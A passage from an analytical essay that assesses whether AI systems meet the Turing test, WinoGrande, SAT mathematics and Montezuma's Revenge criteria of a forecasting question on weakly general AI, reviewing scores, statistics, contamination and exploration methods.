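A test that satisfied both readings would resemble the 2018 Loebner final, but with better statistics. Judges would question a program and a person side by side, in text, for 25 minutes. They could ask anything, including gibberish. They would know how language models tend to fail, and the organisers would tell them to exploit those weaknesses and perhaps reward them for correct verdicts. The human witnesses would have to be strangers to the judges and make a real effort to seem human. A weak program such as ELIZA should also take part, to show that the judges can identify one.

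That leaves the word "reliably". Suppose a program has probability *p* of winning each verdict and, as in 2018, needs at least two verdicts out of four. If the verdicts are independent, its chance of the medal is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − 4*p*(1 − *p*)³

A perfect imitation of a person would have *p* = 0.5 and a 69% chance of winning the medal. It would fail nearly one contest in three through bad luck, a problem also noted in the LessWrong post. ELIZA, with *p* = 0.23, would win 23% of the time. One contest with four judges is therefore a very poor measure of reliability.

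If "reliably" meant winning nine such contests out of ten, a program would need *p* of about 0.68, so judges would have to find it considerably more convincing than real people. That seems a strange requirement for a test of imitation. GPT-4.5 reached that level against lay judges in five minutes, but GPT-5 did not in fifteen. Adding judges does not solve the problem while the pass mark stays at half the votes. With 100 judges, a perfect imitation would get at least 50 votes only 54% of the time.

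Jones and Bergen used a different rule, under which a system passes if interrogators are not significantly better than chance at picking out the human. A system can easily pass in a small experiment, because with few games, few differences from chance are statistically significant. LLaMa-3.1-405B passed among the undergraduates with 49 wins in 108 games, or 45%. That result is also compatible with a true win rate of about 38%, at which judges would pick out the human about 62% of the time.

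A better rule would fix a margin in advance. For example, a program could pass if the results rule out, with 95% confidence, a win rate below 40%. A perfect imitation would then need about 150 games to have an 80% chance of passing. GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B each played about that many of the fifteen-minute games, and both would have passed easily, though their judges were laypeople.

With informed judges and 25-minute conversations, 150 games would take 62.5 hours of judging. Thirty judges and thirty human witnesses would each need a little over two hours.

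## The two written tests: Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics

Every question in the tests for the second and third criteria has one official answer, so a program can mark them without judges. Researchers have published scores for many AI systems, but it is still unsettled which of those scores satisfy the wording of the criteria.

### How a Winograd schema works

Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis contains a sentence that shows how much a reader has to know to understand a pronoun: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed an AI test made up of such pairs, which he named Winograd schemas. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the test began and how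 AI systems came to pass it. Ernest Davis and his co-author Leora Morgenstern had helped to create the test.

In the first sentence of the best-known pair, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. In the second, "small" replaces "large", and "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so to tell what "it" means, a reader has to know that an object must be smaller than its container.

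Each test question uses only one sentence of a pair, picked at random, and asks what the pronoun refers to. A program that always chose the noun nearest the pronoun would be right about one sentence and wrong about the other, so its expected score would be 50%, the same as guessing.

Levesque also wanted pairs that could not be solved by shortcuts. He would have rejected a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant. He would also have rejected one about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in ordinary text. Without such shortcuts, he argued, the test would be easier to mark and harder to cheat than a Turing test. Aguirre's question requires an AI system to pass both the Turing test and the Winograd schema test, which Levesque proposed as its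 replacement.

### Why the original set was not enough

Good schemas are hard to write, because both sentences have to sound natural and many ideas work for only one of them. Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour. Researchers usually report results on a version with just 273 sentences.

The test ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Six programs answered 60 pronoun questions, and the best got 58% right. *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, which Aguirre posted under the name Anthony (2018), asked Metaculus users to predict the result of a later round. The 77 forecasters expected a score of 88.7%, but that round never took place, and Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" at the end of 2020.

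Critics complained that luck matters too much in such a small set. If ten programs guess at random, the chance that at least one scores above 55% is more than one in three. Kocijan and colleagues reply that even 100 questions easily separate a program that guesses from a person, who gets about 95% right. That is true, but judging whether a system meets a 90% pass mark takes more questions. A system whose true accuracy is 88% would reach 90% by luck about one time in six on 273 questions, but only about one time in 200 on 1,767 questions.

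Some sentences also contained unintended shortcuts. Other researchers found that word associations alone would solve 37 of the 273. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so a program that only counts how often words appear together can work out that "it" is the roof.

An AI system reached 90% on this set before the weak AGI question opened. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reports that the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1% after extra training on thousands of similar questions. That is 246 correct answers out of 273, the minimum needed to reach 90%. In May 2020, GPT-3 scored 89.7%, or 245 correct answers, with one worked example in its instructions. Aguirre presumably asked for a "robust version" of the test because he knew the original was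 almost beaten.

### How researchers built WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues, who worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, built WinoGrande in two stages.

To build WinoGrande, researchers first paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 40 cents for each pair of sentences. The questions have a gap to fill instead of a pronoun, but otherwise follow Levesque's pattern. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article, which kept the workers from returning to the same few topics. Three other workers checked each of the about 77,000 questions produced, and about 53,000 passed. A question passed if it had a clear answer that most of the checkers found and that the words around the gap did not give away on their own.

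The second stage was a filter called AfLite, which looks for giveaways that people do not notice. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discarded those questions, and used the trained model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers. They then trained 64 classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, to guess the answers to the rest by weighting the numbers and adding them up. If most of the classifiers get a question right, it probably contains a statistical pattern unrelated to common sense. In each round the filter deleted up to 500 questions that the classifiers had answered correctly at least 75% of the time, and it stopped when fewer than 500 questions met that threshold.

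One deleted pair says that William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak in one sentence and very strong in the other. A program can match the negative word with the beginner and the positive word with the advanced climber without knowing anything about climbing. A pair that was kept says that Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more time in the other.

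The filter left 12,282 questions: 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation (a practice test with public answers) and 1,767 for a final test with secret answers. The researchers also released about 31,000 of the rejected questions as extra training material, for a total of 43,972. People scored 94.0% on the final test, and RoBERTa scored 79.1%. The human score uses the majority answer of three workers per question, so one person would probably do slightly worse.

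RoBERTa reached 79.1% only when its training included the questions that the filter had rejected. When it trained only on the 9,248 questions that passed the filter, it did no better than chance. The smaller amount of training cannot be the main reason, because it scored 74.7% with 10,234 questions from the full collection. Perhaps a model learns what the task is from the rejected questions, which are easier. Or the filter may have missed some giveaways, and a model learns to use them by training on the rejected questions.

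Kocijan and colleagues found more obvious flaws. In one question, a doctor diagnoses one man with bipolar disorder and another with anxiety, and the reader must say which of them had terrible nerves, which word association is enough to answer. Another question asks what is square in a sentence that already describes the tablecloths as square and the tables as round. They also found that 56% of the filtered questions had lost their twin, while Sakaguchi and colleagues had put the share at about a third. Simple rules score 50% on paired questions but can score higher on questions without a twin.

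WinoGrande is therefore robust only compared with the original. But a score of 90% on it should still count, because the criterion lists it by name.

### Which systems have reached 90%

GPT-3 was the first major language model to appear after the weak AGI question opened. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that it scored between 88.3% and 89.7% on the original schemas. On WinoGrande it scored 70.2% with no worked examples in its prompt, 73.2% with one and 77.7% with several. The gap of more than ten points suggests that WinoGrande was harder, at least for a model with no special training on it.

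Progress was faster among models that did have special training. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of one particular task, in this case WinoGrande's own training questions. The first system to pass 90% this way was UNICORN, which *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) introduced in March 2021. Its developers took Google's language model T5, trained it on five other sets of common-sense questions and then on WinoGrande. It scored 91.3% on the final test, about 20 correct answers more than it needed. (The paper itself gives a figure of 86.6%, but this is an average over training sets of different sizes. The accuracy after full training comes from the public leaderboard, by way of Kocijan and colleagues.)

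Less than a year later, *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) reported the highest score, 96.1% on the validation questions, two points above the human score on the same questions. The model was a fine-tuned Google model with 269 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

General-purpose models stayed below the 90% threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 87.5%, with five worked examples and no fine-tuning. If OpenAI used the validation questions, as most researchers do, GPT-4 needed about 32 more correct answers to reach 90%. The same report lists the 85.1% scored by Google's PaLM as the best earlier result, even among systems with special training. This is wrong, because UNICORN and ST-MoE had both scored higher, and it could lead readers to think that no system had yet reached 90%.

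The table adds two later scores from *WinoWhat* (2025), a study of WinoGrande, and one more from Kocijan and colleagues.

| AI system | Year | Fine-tuned on WinoGrande | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2019 | Yes | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 77.7% |
| UnifiedQA | 2020 | Yes | 89.4% |
| UNICORN | 2021 | Yes | 91.3% |
| ST-MoE-32B | 2022 | Yes | 96.1% |
| PaLM | 2022 | No | 85.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | No | 87.5% |
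| Llama 2 (70B) | 2023 | No | 80.2% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 2024 | No | 83.7% |

WinoGrande scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, probably because developers now prefer harder tests. A current model would very likely pass. Newer models are far more capable in general than GPT-4, and they can work through a question first, whereas GPT-4 had to answer straight away. The margin might still be small. Three people together got 6% of the questions wrong because some are badly written, and better reasoning does not help when the official answer is doubtful.

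ST-MoE's score is suspicious for the same reason. A model that beats people on a test with flawed questions may have learned how the question writers tended to think, as well as some common sense.

### Whether fine-tuning should count

The SAT criterion once limited what a system could train on, so Aguirre had considered training data and chose not to limit it for the pronoun questions. WinoGrande also comes with a training set that developers were expected to use. UNICORN's 91.3% counts under the plain wording of the criterion.

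Kocijan and colleagues make the stronger case about what such a score means. They point out that the schemas were supposed to test programs already said to understand pronouns, so there was no point in training a program to solve them. When the same workers write the training and test questions under the same instructions, a model can learn patterns specific to that set. What it learns may help it only to fill gaps in WinoGrande sentences. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in a February 2011 email to Davis that clever engineers would find tricks for "this very narrow type of linguistic disambiguation problem" without making progress on understanding.

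The requirement for a unified system answers much of this objection. Zoph and colleagues note that a disadvantage of fine-tuning is that each task needs a different model. The copy of ST-MoE that scored 96.1% on WinoGrande was fine-tuned for that task and handled only text, so it could not have read an exam page or played a video game. Its score shows that the Winograd criterion is within reach of AI, but it does not bring the weak AGI question closer to resolution.

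A developer could instead fine-tune a general model on WinoGrande while preserving its other abilities. This would probably have raised GPT-4 to the required score in 2023.

### Contamination

A model's training data can also include test questions by accident. Davis published the original schemas on the web, and language models train on text from the web. OpenAI found some of the schemas in GPT-3's training data but concluded that they had little effect on its score.

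The effect is usually harder to measure. *Task Contamination* (2023) includes results on WNLI, which turns Winograd schemas into true-or-false statements. The earliest OpenAI model tested scored 57.7%, about what a program would get by always giving the more common answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 85.9%. The later model was certainly more capable, but the questions were also more likely to have appeared in its training data, because WNLI's public questions overlap heavily with the original schemas. The scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed to the improvement.

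The answers to WinoGrande's final test are secret, which should keep them out of training data. But this also means researchers cannot mark the test themselves, and *WinoWhat* notes that many instead report results on the 1,267 validation questions, whose answers are public. Most reported scores therefore come from the set that is more likely to be in the training data.

*WinoWhat* offers one remedy, a paraphrase of each WinoGrande sentence. A model should do about as well on the paraphrases if it understands the situation, and worse if it remembers the original sentences. Kocijan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elazar and others changed the form of the task and the training, and made the scoring stricter, to remove shortcuts. The models' performance dropped significantly, but they had been fine-tuned, so the result may not apply to general models.

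The Winograd criterion never had a rule about contamination. A sceptical judge could read the word "robust" as implying one, and might then ask for paraphrased or new questions. New schemas take a long time to write, but Davis produced 60 in 2015 and never published them.

### The SAT paper and its scale

The SAT exam used for the test may date from about 2015 to 2020, and the format changed during that period. *GPT takes the SAT* (Suresh and Rawat, 2024) describes the change. Until 2016 the mathematics section had 54 questions, students could use a calculator throughout, and wrong answers cost points. The new version has 58 questions in two parts, one without a calculator, and no penalty for wrong answers. It added trigonometry and complex numbers and put less weight on geometry. Most questions are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a short answer.

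The raw score is the number of correct answers. The College Board, which runs the SAT, converts it to a scale from 200 to 800 with a table that varies slightly from one exam to the next, so that students who get a harder exam are not at a disadvantage. A percentile then compares the scaled score with other students' scores.

The share of questions a student must answer correctly to reach the 75th percentile depends on how hard the test is, and need not be 75%. On an easy test a student might need 90% to be in the top quarter, while on a hard one 60% might be enough.

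Even published research can confuse these measures. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 47 of 54 mathematics questions correctly on a practice test, or 87.04%, and calls this slightly lower than GPT-4's 87.50%. But GPT-4's figure seems to be its scaled score of 700 divided by 800. The scale starts at 200, so a student with no correct answers would get 25% by this method. The two percentages measure different things and don't show which model did better. The study gives no scaled score or percentile for GPT-4o, and its 54-question test had a newer format than the one in the criterion.

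### Whether 600 was the 75th percentile

The question's text gives 600 as the score needed in 2016. OpenAI's report, using the most recent distributions available in early 2023, puts 590 at about the 70th percentile and 690 at about the 89th. As a rough estimate, a straight line between those points places 600 at the 72nd percentile and the 75th percentile at about 615. The figure of 600 is therefore about right, but the pass mark may be 610 or 620 in some years.

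Suresh and Rawat warn that the same score does not represent the same performance before and after the exam's change of format. That change came in 2016, and the question does not say which version of the exam the 600 comes from. People could therefore dispute whether a system that scored exactly 600 had passed, but a system that scored 700 would pass under either version.

The choice of year could also matter. Suresh and Rawat gave GPT-4 Turbo 50 sampled papers for each year from 2008 to 2023. Its scores rose over the period, and they concluded that the exam had become 71 points easier. They also found that students' average scores had fallen by 36 points. If students do worse, a lower score reaches the same percentile, so a developer free to choose would pick a paper from near the end of the permitted period.

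Their estimate of difficulty assumes that GPT-4 Turbo's scores differ from year to year only because the questions get harder or easier. Contamination could make that assumption false. If more copies of the newer exams were online when OpenAI collected its training data, the model's scores would rise even if the exam's difficulty had not changed.

### What GPT-4 scored

GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics in March 2023, which OpenAI put at about the 89th percentile, well above the pass mark. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 590, ten points below the question's pass mark for 2016.

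OpenAI used recent official exams or exams from study material for 2022 and 2023. The SAT exam may therefore have been slightly newer than the criterion allows, but the format had not changed since 2016. OpenAI first gave the model worked solutions to a similar exam, and let it write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. OpenAI also checked for contamination and found that a minority of the problems across all its exams had been in the training data. It ran each exam again without those problems and reported the lower of the two scores.

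This test differed slightly from the one in the criterion, which requires the model to work "using just images of the exam pages". OpenAI gave GPT-4 the questions as text and inserted the diagrams as pictures. It also tested a version that received only a meaningless file name in place of each diagram. That version scored 690, only ten points lower than the version that received the diagrams.

Nobody appears to have published an SAT mathematics score from page images alone. A model taking the test this way would have to read printed fractions, exponents and tables as well as diagrams. Misreadings would lose it some points, but GPT-4 had scored 100 points above the passing mark, and OpenAI reported that it handled documents with text and diagrams about as well as plain text. GPT-4 would probably have passed this version in 2023.

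Current models are far beyond this level. According to *hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, and its problems are much harder than anything on the SAT.

### What the deleted limit would have ruled out

Almost any model trained on a large part of the web would have risked breaking the old limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Suresh and Rawat collected SAT exams from 2008 to 2023 from test-preparation websites, which a developer's web crawler could also find. GPT-4 might have failed because of this limit, despite scoring in the 89th percentile. OpenAI checked for the particular questions in its tests but did not count the other SAT exams in the training data.

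OpenAI also added part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, to GPT-4's training data. The limit would have allowed this, because the problems are distinct from SAT questions.

To comply, a developer would have had to search the training data for SAT papers, including partial copies and reworded questions, and remove them before training. Fixing an existing model would have required retraining it, at enormous cost. Without the limit, GPT-4's score counts unless a judge objects to the missing page images.

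### How the two criteria stand

AI has met the Winograd criterion as written. The specialized model UNICORN met it first, in March 2021, and the strongest evidence is the 96.1% that ST-MoE-32B, also a specialized model, scored in February 2022. The highest score in the table for a general-purpose model is GPT-4's 87.5%, from March 2023, so the claim that a unified system can reach 90% relies on the improvement in models since then. That is a strong argument, but a judge might want a published score, and there isn't one.

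The case for the SAT criterion is stronger because the best evidence comes from a general-purpose model. GPT-4 passed in March 2023 with a score of 700, and the only thing left to show is that a model can do this from images of the exam pages. A developer could settle both criteria in an afternoon by giving a current model photographs of a 2019 SAT paper and the 1,267 WinoGrande validation questions.

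## The video game test: Montezuma's Revenge

The fourth criterion is the only one from reinforcement learning, and in January 2020 *Montezuma's Revenge* was that field's best-known hard case. Programs that played many other Atari games well could not score a point in it.

### The pyramid and its rooms

Parker Brothers published the game for the Atari 2600 console in 1984. The player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through a pyramid, where he climbs ladders and ropes, jumps over gaps, avoids skulls and other enemies, and collects keys that open doors. Some rooms are dark unless he has found a torch.

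*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) describes three levels, each a pyramid of 24 rooms. The game continues after the third level, but according to Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, the later levels differ only in the timing of events and the score on the screen. "All 24 rooms" must therefore mean the rooms of one level, most naturally the first.

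Joe starts near the top of the pyramid and finishes the first level in a room at the bottom left. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) maps the route. The player needs three of the level's four keys and has to save two of them until the third-to-last room. The route passes through at least 15 of the 24 rooms, so a player can finish the level without seeing the other nine.

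Points are rare. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to earn the first ones Joe has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy, and climb another ladder to reach a golden key. Lintunen and Machado estimate that this takes a program about 70 decisions. A fatal mistake on the way sends Joe back without any points.

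### What 100 hours of play amounts to

An Atari game shows 60 pictures, or frames, per second. The criterion's limit of 100 hours is therefore

100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21,600,000 frames

Programs usually choose an action once every four frames and hold it in between, so the 100-hour budget gives them 5.4 million decisions. Lintunen and Machado use the same conversion, stopping each game after 27,000 decisions, or 108,000 frames, which they equate to about 30 minutes. The budget is enough for 200 games of that length.

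The test's limit of 100 hours of play is a lot of practice for a person but very little for a reinforcement learning program. A standard experiment on Atari games lasts 200 million frames, or 926 hours of play, more than nine times the limit.

### Why trial and error failed

DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN), the program that made Atari games a popular test of AI in 2015, learned to estimate how many points each action would eventually bring. It usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, in case that turned out better. In many Atari games, random button presses soon earn some points, and the program can learn from those points.

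In *Montezuma's Revenge*, random actions almost never earn a reward. Suppose, to simplify, that half of the possible actions are acceptable at each of the 70 decisions before the first key. A program acting at random would then get through all 70 about once in 10²¹ attempts, and the 100-hour limit allows only about 77,000 attempts of that length. The real odds are better, because the program can recover from many wrong moves. But DQN, which uses rewards to learn which actions to prefer, still scored zero after 200 million frames.

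Researchers responded by adding a second reward, for novelty. The simplest version counts how often the program has been in each situation and gives a larger reward for rarer ones. Exact counts are useless when almost every screen differs slightly from the last, so *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* introduced "pseudo-counts", which treat a new screen as partly familiar if it resembles earlier ones. After 50 million frames, a DQN program with this bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for the same program without it.

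The experiment used 231 hours of play, a little over twice the later budget. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* notes that no earlier program had visited more than three rooms without adjustments specific to this game. Its own method visited 14 rooms.

### Random Network Distillation

The next large advance came from OpenAI, where Burda, Edwards and colleagues replaced counting with a prediction problem whose answer has nothing to do with the game (*Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, 2018).

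The method, RND for short, uses two neural networks besides the one that plays. The first has random settings that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second trains on the screens that the program has already seen and learns to predict those numbers, so its error is usually larger for unfamiliar screens. The program receives this error as a reward, in addition to any points from the game. When Joe enters a new room, the reward is large. It shrinks as the room becomes familiar, so the program has to explore other places to keep getting large rewards.

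Earlier curiosity methods had the program predict what would happen next and rewarded it when it predicted badly. A well-known flaw is that such a program will keep watching a television showing static, because static is unpredictable. In RND, the correct prediction depends only on the current screen, so randomness in the game does not produce a permanent reward.

Burda and colleagues also let the curiosity reward carry over from one game to the next, because a reward that stopped at "game over" would make the program avoid dangerous jumps even when something new lay beyond them. With only the curiosity reward and not the score, the program consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21.

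With both rewards, the best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. OpenAI's announcement, *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, states that RND "periodically finds all 24 rooms". RND used no human demonstrations and did not read the game's internal memory. On a generous reading, it had therefore met the part of the criterion about rooms more than a year before Aguirre wrote the criterion.

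Most of the experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames, which is 9,120 hours of play, or more than a year without a break. This is 91 times the 100-hour limit.

RND played 128 copies of the game at once and learned from all of them together. Each copy ran for about 15.4 million frames, or 71 hours, so RND would be within the limit if only the time on one copy counted. But the criterion sets the limit at the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, and the natural reading is to add up the time on all the copies, since otherwise a developer could meet any time limit by running more of them.

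### Go-Explore

A program rewarded for novelty may explore the start of a corridor, use up most of the reward there, go off in another direction, and never return to explore the rest. Researchers at Uber designed Go-Explore to prevent this by having the program record where it has been and deliberately go back.

The method first shrinks each screen to a coarse image, so that moments that look nearly the same fall into one "cell". For every cell it stores a saved copy of the game and the best route found so far. It then repeats a short cycle:

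1. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells that it has seldom visited or chosen.
2. It restores the saved game at that point.
3. It plays random actions from there for a while.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, along with better routes to old ones.

The random play is no more sophisticated than DQN's, but it starts from the edge of the explored area, so the program does not have to get past every earlier obstacle again before trying something new.

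*Go-Explore* (2019) reports that this first phase visited a mean of 35 rooms in 1.2 billion frames. Since a level has 24 rooms, many runs must have got well into level 2. Fifty-seven of the 100 runs finished level 1, and one also finished level 2. The 1.2 billion frames equal 5,556 hours of play, about 56 times the budget.

The first phase produces only a recording of a good run, so a second phase uses reinforcement learning to train a program that can play. The program practises from a point near the end of the recording. Once it can finish from there, its starting point moves back a little, and this continues until it can play from the beginning. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) had used a similar approach with a recording of one person's game, and its program reached a score of 74,500. Go-Explore made its own recordings, so it did not need a human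 player.

The restored games are a bigger problem for the criterion than the frame count. The rule allows only "standard controls", and a player with a joystick cannot jump back to an arbitrary earlier moment. Restoring a game also lowers the frame count, because the journey back uses no frames. If a typical return took one minute of play, or 3,600 frames, and the program then explored for 400 frames, walking back each time would multiply the frame count by ten.

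The first phase also ran on a version of the game without randomness, in which the same button presses always give the same result. Other researchers often object to this because a program can succeed by memorising a sequence of presses. Many now use "sticky actions", which repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the program chooses. The criterion does not require randomness, so its absence is not a reason to reject a result.

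### Agent57

DeepMind announced Agent57 at the end of March 2020, two months after the weak AGI question opened. Agent57 was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, which gave it its name.

Agent57 combined two kinds of novelty. One came from RND's prediction error and faded over the course of training. The other reset with each game and compared the current screen with a memory of earlier moments in the same game. A room that was familiar from previous games could therefore still be worth visiting in a new one. Agent57 also learned a range of strategies, from ones that strongly favored novelty to ones that mainly pursued points, and a separate controller chose among them based on which had been working well.

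Agent57 used neither saved games nor demonstrations, but it needed far more play than the test allows. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) puts Agent57's budget at roughly 1,000 times its own, which was 60 million frames for most experiments. That implies about 60 billion frames, or more than 30 years of continuous play, which is nearly 2,800 times the test's 100-hour budget.

Researchers usually compare Agent57 with other agents by score, and it is hard to find a count of the rooms it visited. Its successor, MEME, scored 9,429 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, not much more than RND's 8,152. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports both scores. Agent57 stood out for handling all 57 games with one method rather than for its performance on this game.

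### More economical methods

Researchers have since greatly reduced the number of frames needed. Carlson's experiments came closest to the limit, with Go-Explore reaching the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of runs. The successful runs took a median of 42 million frames, or 194 hours of play, which is just under twice the limit.

Carlson's own method, TopoExplore, is the same as Go-Explore except that it looks for holes in the explored area, such as an unvisited room surrounded by visited ones, and starts more often from the places around them. Such rooms were rare in this game. TopoExplore found rooms faster at first, with a median lead of two rooms after a million frames, but the lead then disappeared. It reached all 24 rooms in 60% of runs, at a median of 43 million frames.

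Both methods restored saved games, so their frame counts leave out the frames it would have taken to play back to those points. Both also used cells based on knowledge of this game, such as Joe's position and the keys he holds, whereas the 2019 experiment had used only shrunken screens. A strict judge could object that a program given hand-made information about keys and positions is not working from "just visual inputs".

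Mhammedi and Cohan, who work at Google Research, also use saved games but keep no archive of cells. Their method, GowU, runs a group of game copies using mostly random actions. When Joe dies in one copy, the method replaces it with a duplicate of the one with the most points. RND's prediction error breaks ties in favour of unfamiliar places. Each run on *Montezuma's Revenge* used 400 million frames, still more than 18 times the budget, and that count excludes the later training of programs on recordings from the runs. Those programs scored 196,312 on average, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore without game-specific knowledge.

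A program can earn very high scores like these while leaving several rooms unexplored. In 51 of the 57 Go-Explore runs that finished level 1, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug known as the "treasure room curse". Mhammedi and Cohan discovered another bug and had to block it.

Methods without saved games fit the rule better, but they are slower. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a program rewarded for improving its predictions, not for getting them wrong. It reached a "non-trivial" score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. If a step is one decision, 20 million steps are almost four times the 5.4 million in the budget, and a non-trivial score requires far less than exploring 24 rooms.

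The most promising recent program of this kind is Wayfarer, which Lintunen and Machado introduced in October 2026. It plays one copy of the game from start to finish, with sticky actions and no demonstrations. Its main idea is to learn skills that last many button presses and then treat each skill as a single choice.

To find the skills, Wayfarer learns a map that places situations near each other if they tend to follow one another closely in time. Two screens from the same part of a room are close on this map, while screens from opposite ends of the pyramid are far apart. Wayfarer then trains ten skills, each moving Joe as far as possible in some direction on the map. One takes him right and down ladders, and another takes him left by way of any ropes. With these skills, the program can reach the first key in a handful of choices instead of 70.

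The skills also work in new rooms. Lintunen and Machado took a copy of the program from very early in training, after about 800,000 frames (less than four hours of play), when it had seen only the first room. When they started it in other rooms, two of the skills still made it use ladders or ropes and avoid the skulls.

After 200 million frames, the middle run of five averaged 5,108 points, slightly above the human reference score of 4,753. DreamerV3, a strong program that learns partly from imagined play, reached 2,524, and DQN still scored zero. Lintunen and Machado do not give a total number of rooms. Their method reached its score without saved games, but it took 926 hours of play, more than nine times the limit.

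The table compares the methods. "Saved games" means that the program could restore earlier moments.

| Method | Rooms visited | Frames | Multiple of the 100-hour budget | Special help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2016 | 2 | 50 million | 2.3 | None |
| DQN with novelty bonus, 2016 | 15 | 50 million | 2.3 | None |
| RND, 2018 | Often 22 | 1.97 billion | 91 | None |
| Go-Explore, 2019 | 35 on average, across levels | 1.2 billion | 56 | Saved games |
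| Agent57, 2020 | – | About 60 billion | About 2,800 | None |
| Go-Explore, 2026 experiment | 24 in 62% of runs | 42 million (median) | 1.9 | Saved games, game-specific knowledge |
| TopoExplore, 2026 | 24 in 60% of runs | 43 million (median) | 2.0 | Saved games, game-specific knowledge |
| GowU, 2026 | – | 400 million | 19 | Saved games |
| Wayfarer, 2026 | – | 200 million | 9.3 | None |

None of these results shows a program that explores all 24 rooms within the budget using only the screen and the joystick.

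### Metaculus's question about learning the game in 30 minutes

Metaculus has a separate question with a much tighter limit. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when AI will be able to do so in less than 30 minutes. That is 108,000 frames, or one two-hundredth of the budget in the weak AGI question. (The criterion links to a "closely-related question", but presumably an older one, since this one opened a year after Aguirre's.)

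The question was still open in November 2025, when the median forecast from its 62 forecasters was 29 April 2026. A month earlier, the page for Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) listed the date as 28 February 2026. The estimate moved two months later in about one month, which often happens when an event seems close and then doesn't happen.

Both dates were well before October 2027, the median for weakly general AI in late October 2025. Forecasters probably expected the faster feat to come first because the 30-minute question asks about AI of any kind, so a program that only plays this game could presumably count. However, few people forecast on that question, and some may not have updated their forecasts for years.

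### OpenAI's Operator and a simplified game

Unlike a reinforcement learning program, which has to discover by accident that a key is worth picking up, a general-purpose language model has already learned about keys, doors and ladders from text, possibly including a guide to *Montezuma's Revenge*. The lack of early points is therefore a much smaller problem for it. Its difficulties are seeing where Joe is and pressing the buttons at the right moment.

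In an early attempt in January 2025, the GitHub user koratkar (2025) tested the first version of Operator, an OpenAI system that looks at a web browser's screen and clicks and types. The finished write-up, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, argues that the criterion was by then satisfied "per its original intention".

Operator played a simple platform game instead of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The user koratkar had made the game with another AI model and adjusted it so that Operator could recognise the objects. A black square replaced Joe and had to reach a green circle on the top level.

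Operator worked out how to use a poorly explained grappling tool, but it got stuck on a ladder. The square climbed too slowly for Operator to see it moving, so Operator kept giving up and trying something else. After several failed attempts, koratkar told Operator to keep pressing "up" and wait for a message that it had reached the top. Operator then finished the game, which took about ten minutes in total.

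The attempt is evidence that Operator could take advice and change its plan. It is weak evidence about the criterion, because the game was much easier and had far fewer than 24 rooms, and a person supplied the decisive hint. The write-up describes the visual demands and "motor complexity" of the real game as far beyond Operator's abilities. Those demands are part of what the criterion tests, since it requires visual input and standard controls.

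### GPT-6 Astra reaches the end of level 3

By September 2026, a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was playing the real game. The investor Joey Krug released a video of it playing through level 3, which covers practically everything in the game because the later levels are nearly identical. In 2019, only one of Go-Explore's 100 runs with shrunken screens finished level 2 in the algorithm's first phase.

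The run is therefore far stronger evidence than the Operator attempt. But whether it meets the criterion depends on details that a video of the screen cannot fully show, and no complete log of the run appears to be public. There also appears to be no later run with a published room count.

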